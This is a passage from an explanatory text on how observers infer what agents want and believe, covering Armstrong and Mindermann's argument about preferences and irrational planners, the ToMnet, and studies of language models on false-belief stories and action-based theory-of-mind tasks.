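The probabilities 0.8 and 0.1 come from a model of how the robot chooses its actions. Chris Baker and colleagues, who developed this approach in papers of 2011 and 2017 under the name Bayesian theory of mind, modelled agents as planners that usually choose what serves their wants, given their beliefs, but sometimes make mistakes. A common version of this assumption makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(value of the action). If passing the station is worth 1.39 units more than stopping to a hungry robot, it is e^1.39 ≈ 4 times as likely to pass as to stop, so it passes with probability 0.8. If stopping is worth 2.20 units more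 than passing to a thirsty robot, it is e^2.20 ≈ 9 times as likely to stop as to pass, so it passes with probability 0.1.

### Any want fits, given the right mistakes

Inferring what an agent wants depends heavily on this assumption about planning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without it. They divide an agent into a reward, which is what it wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill and errors. The observer has to recover both from behaviour alone.

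They show that it can't. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. A robot that passes the water and drives to the food might have any of these combinations:

| What it wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Food | Chooses actions that lead to food |
| To avoid food | Always chooses the worst action for what it wants |
| To make exactly the movements that it makes | Takes whatever is most rewarding at that moment |
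| Nothing | Behaves in this way whatever it wants |

Once the details are filled in, all four predict the same behaviour in every situation, so more observation can't distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the agent's entire policy from the start. More data does resolve some other ambiguities. If a robot drives to a spot that is both light and warm, for example, the observer can wait until the light and warmth are in different places and see which one the robot approaches.

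Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any full explanation of a robot's behaviour contains enough information to work out that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The explanation that the robot wants to do exactly what it does adds only a few lines to that description, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. A sensible explanation is longer because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. The opposite explanation, in which the robot has the reverse wants and plans in reverse, is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one.

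The argument assumes a programming language that can express such operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also can't prove that sensible explanations are longer, because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". They conjecture that they are, citing evidence that people's judgements of rationality are detailed and vary between cultures. The claim about opposites is a serious problem even without this conjecture.

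How much this matters depends on the observer's purpose. An observer that only predicts can use any of the four explanations, but one that tries to help the robot will bring food if it accepts the first and take food away if it accepts the second. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is" without further assumptions.

### What an extra assumption buys

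They call the missing ingredient a normative assumption, an assumption about which wants are plausible or what counts as roughly rational. If the observer assumes that agents mostly choose what serves their wants, it can reject the explanation that the robot hates food and always does the wrong thing. When Langosco and colleagues compared goals with fixed rules on a grid, they similarly decided beforehand how plausible each goal and rule was.

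Inferring an agent's goal from its actions usually involves assuming that its mistakes are occasional and random, which fails when the mistakes are systematic. Suppose a thirsty robot knows where the water is, but a steering fault carries it past the station every time. If the observer assumes random slips, each pass is eight times as likely from a hungry robot as from a thirsty one. After three passes, an observer that started with even odds puts them at 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 to 1 and is wrongly 99.8% sure that the robot is hungry.

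Owain Evans and colleagues dealt with this by adding particular faults, such as planning only a few steps ahead, to the list of hypotheses and inferring them together with the agent's preferences. An observer of the faulty robot could likewise include "the steering sticks" as a possibility. This works for faults somebody has thought of, but people have many others, and their size is hard to determine. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To work out what someone really thinks chocolate is worth, an observer would need to know how much the digits changed the price they would pay.

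Evolutionary history can be a misleading source of assumptions about what an agent wants, though it may look neutral because selection should have favoured wants that helped the agent's ancestors. Armstrong and Mindermann reject it as a source for people, whose goals certainly differ from what evolution selects for. Relying on it would be risky for simulated animals too. Kanagawa and Doya's agents evolved to like seeing pitfalls, which drained their energy, so an observer who assumed the agents disliked whatever drained it would have been wrong.

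Yet people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They don't establish where those assumptions come from, but one possibility is that people use themselves as a model for other people.

### Does an observer need wants of its own?

Philosophers such as Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman have defended the simulation view, which holds that we predict what others will do by imagining ourselves in their place and noticing what we would do. Saglimbeni and Parisi's robots have most of the parts this would need. One of them could set its own water-level input to another robot's level, feed its sensors the other's view, disconnect its wheels and see which way its network would steer. A robot without a thirst signal could not do this, because it would have no input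 to change. On this view, an observer needs wants at least roughly like those it attributes to others.

Simulation needs little data about others, and it comes with a normative assumption that others plan as the simulating agent does. This assumption causes errors when others are different, as with the player in Lenaerts and colleagues' model who always assumed that her opponent shared her starting belief. The neuroscience evidence is mixed. Kim and Lipson list two papers that support the simulation view, one that opposes it, and two that support a rival view that the brain has structures dedicated to theory of mind.

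The theory-theory, another rival, holds that a child builds up general knowledge of how minds work, much as it learns how objects fall. If that is right, an observer could in principle learn about thirst without ever being thirsty. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, support this possibility with a neural network, the ToMnet, that only observes agents and predicts their behaviour. One part summarises how an agent behaved in past episodes, another summarises the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict the agent's next action.

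In one experiment, the agents lived on an 11-by-11 grid with four objects, and each agent had its own favourite. A fifth of them received a large penalty for every move, so they usually took the nearest object. After observing an agent take a long route to an object, the ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek the same object again from anywhere on a new grid. When the agent had taken the nearest object, the ToMnet's predictions were less certain, because the agent might have preferred that object or might have been avoiding the penalty for moving.

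They also built a version of Maxi's test. Agents could see only a five-by-five area around themselves and had to visit one location before going to their favourite object. Sometimes the objects swapped places when the agent reached that first location. If the swap happened out of sight, the agent still headed for the object's old place. The ToMnet saw the whole grid, including the swap, and correctly predicted that the agent would do this, even when its training had included no swaps.

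The ToMnet has no hunger, no reward for reaching objects and no actions of its own, so at least in this small world, an observer can predict what an agent wants without wanting anything itself. It may not need an explicit concept of belief either, because a network could pass the test by learning that distant changes rarely affect an agent's next move. Rabinowitz and colleagues made this shortcut harder to use by mixing agents with different fields of view, so that the network had to infer from past behaviour how far each one could see. The network learned the difference, though its predictions never changed sharply at the edge of an agent's view.

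Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to the ToMnet. Its summaries grouped agents by favourite object, but its developers could interpret the groups as preferences only because they had set the rewards. To get the network to report agents' beliefs explicitly, they trained it on beliefs that the agents reported. They acknowledge that observers in the real world rarely have such rich data.

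An observer needs something like a want of its own to use its predictions. Kim and Lipson's observer could have moved the light anywhere, and it chose where based on the aim they had given it, which was to trap the actor. The ToMnet made predictions but did not act on them. Later work builds the ToMnet's design into agents that act. *ToMCAT* (2025) describes a version for teams, in which a single model predicts several types of teammate from the viewpoint of different observers.

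### False-belief stories and small changes

Language models are learned predictors on a much larger scale. Whether or not they have goals of their own, researchers can give them false-belief tests, such as asking where Maxi will look for his chocolate after someone moves it while he is away.

In early tests, language models solved many false-belief tasks, but small changes to a task could make them fail. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-old children, using 40 newly written tasks that it could not have memorised. In 2023, Tomer Ullman had altered a standard story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. He made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person would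 expect chocolate.

Newer models make fewer mistakes. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested several, including GPT-5 and Claude. Most of them were trained to write out their reasoning before answering. All of the models scored perfectly on three standard false-belief stories, and on three second-order stories only Grok-3-mini made a mistake.

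De Haan and colleagues also wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. On all but two especially difficult types of story, Claude averaged 0.7 out of 1 without reasoning and 1.0 with it. The researchers think reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and doubt that it gives them a new way of thinking about minds.

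Almost every model failed the two difficult types. In one example, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. The flower is apparently in plain view when Adu comes home, so he has no reason to search the chest. Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues attribute the failure to an inability to picture the scene. Claude's explanation suggests that it may also have matched the story to a familiar pattern. But the models must do more than match patterns, since they passed most of the other altered stories.

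Some evidence suggests that language models keep a character's belief separate from the facts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two small models as the models processed false-belief stories. The classifiers could separately recover what the character believed and what the reader knew. Altering the activity in the directions the classifiers had found also changed the models' answers, so this information probably influences their output.

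### From answers to actions

A model that can report what someone believes may still fail to use that information. *SimpleToM* (2024) showed this with short stories about people who don't know something important, each followed by questions about what the person knows, what they will do and whether their behaviour is reasonable. For example, a shopper might pick up a sealed packet without knowing that the contents are mouldy, and so will probably pay for it. The models of the time were much better at saying what the person knew than at predicting or judging their behaviour.

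Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found the same gap in small open models. Llama-3.1-8B identified what a character knew 99.4% of the time but predicted the character's behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%. The model may have done worse than that because it predicted what someone who knew all the facts would do.

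A reminder of the character's mental state raised the score to 63.2%, and adding a little extra training raised it to 69.7%. So part of the problem was failing to apply an available answer. But showing Llama worked examples raised its score for predicting behaviour to 66.0% while lowering its score for judging whether behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. The gap was also much smaller on another set of stories, and one model showed the reverse pattern on a third, so the gap depends partly on the test.

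In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks that required them to act. For example, a model might have to make a character named Liam believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it isn't. It did this by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms to control which events they saw. In another version of the same tasks, the model read a story and answered questions about it. The table gives the share of the 440 false-belief tasks that each model passed.

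| Model | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

GPT-5 scored lowest of these four on questions and by far the highest in action. It succeeded at 74 tasks in action after failing the matching questions, so a question-and-answer test can underestimate a model as well as overestimate it. Slater and colleagues don't know why GPT-5 differs, but suggest that training models to act as agents may help them with tasks that require action.

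GPT-5 was also the only model to beat the 40 human participants, who were recruited online. But people's pass rates on false-belief tasks varied less across settings such as a hotel or a hospital, typically by about 2 percentage points, compared with about 4 for GPT-5. The tasks were fairly simple because the characters always went where the model sent them and never tried to work out what it was doing.

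In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the employee's expectations. In some runs, the researchers first asked the model to predict the employer's choice, and the best reply to that prediction became the model's move.

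| Model | Average payoff | Payoff when predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | At chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

Only GPT-5 and the predicting version of GPT-4.1 did about as well as people. In a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 did better than people and adjusted how many steps it reasoned ahead.

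Predicting first helped every model that tried it, including two whose predictions were no better than chance. Those two can't have gained by reading the opponent accurately. Groups that changed their choices more often also tended to earn more, so predicting first may have helped partly by making the models harder for the employer to anticipate. A better score in a social game is therefore weak evidence that an agent represents the other player more accurately, unless researchers also check its predictions.

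The models in these four studies all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The studies also focus on beliefs, and Slater and colleagues note that theirs does not show how models would handle desires or intentions. A test based on the water station could vary both beliefs and desires. The model would watch a robot pass the station, sometimes with a clear view of it and sometimes without, and would have to decide what to bring the robot and whether to tell it about the water.
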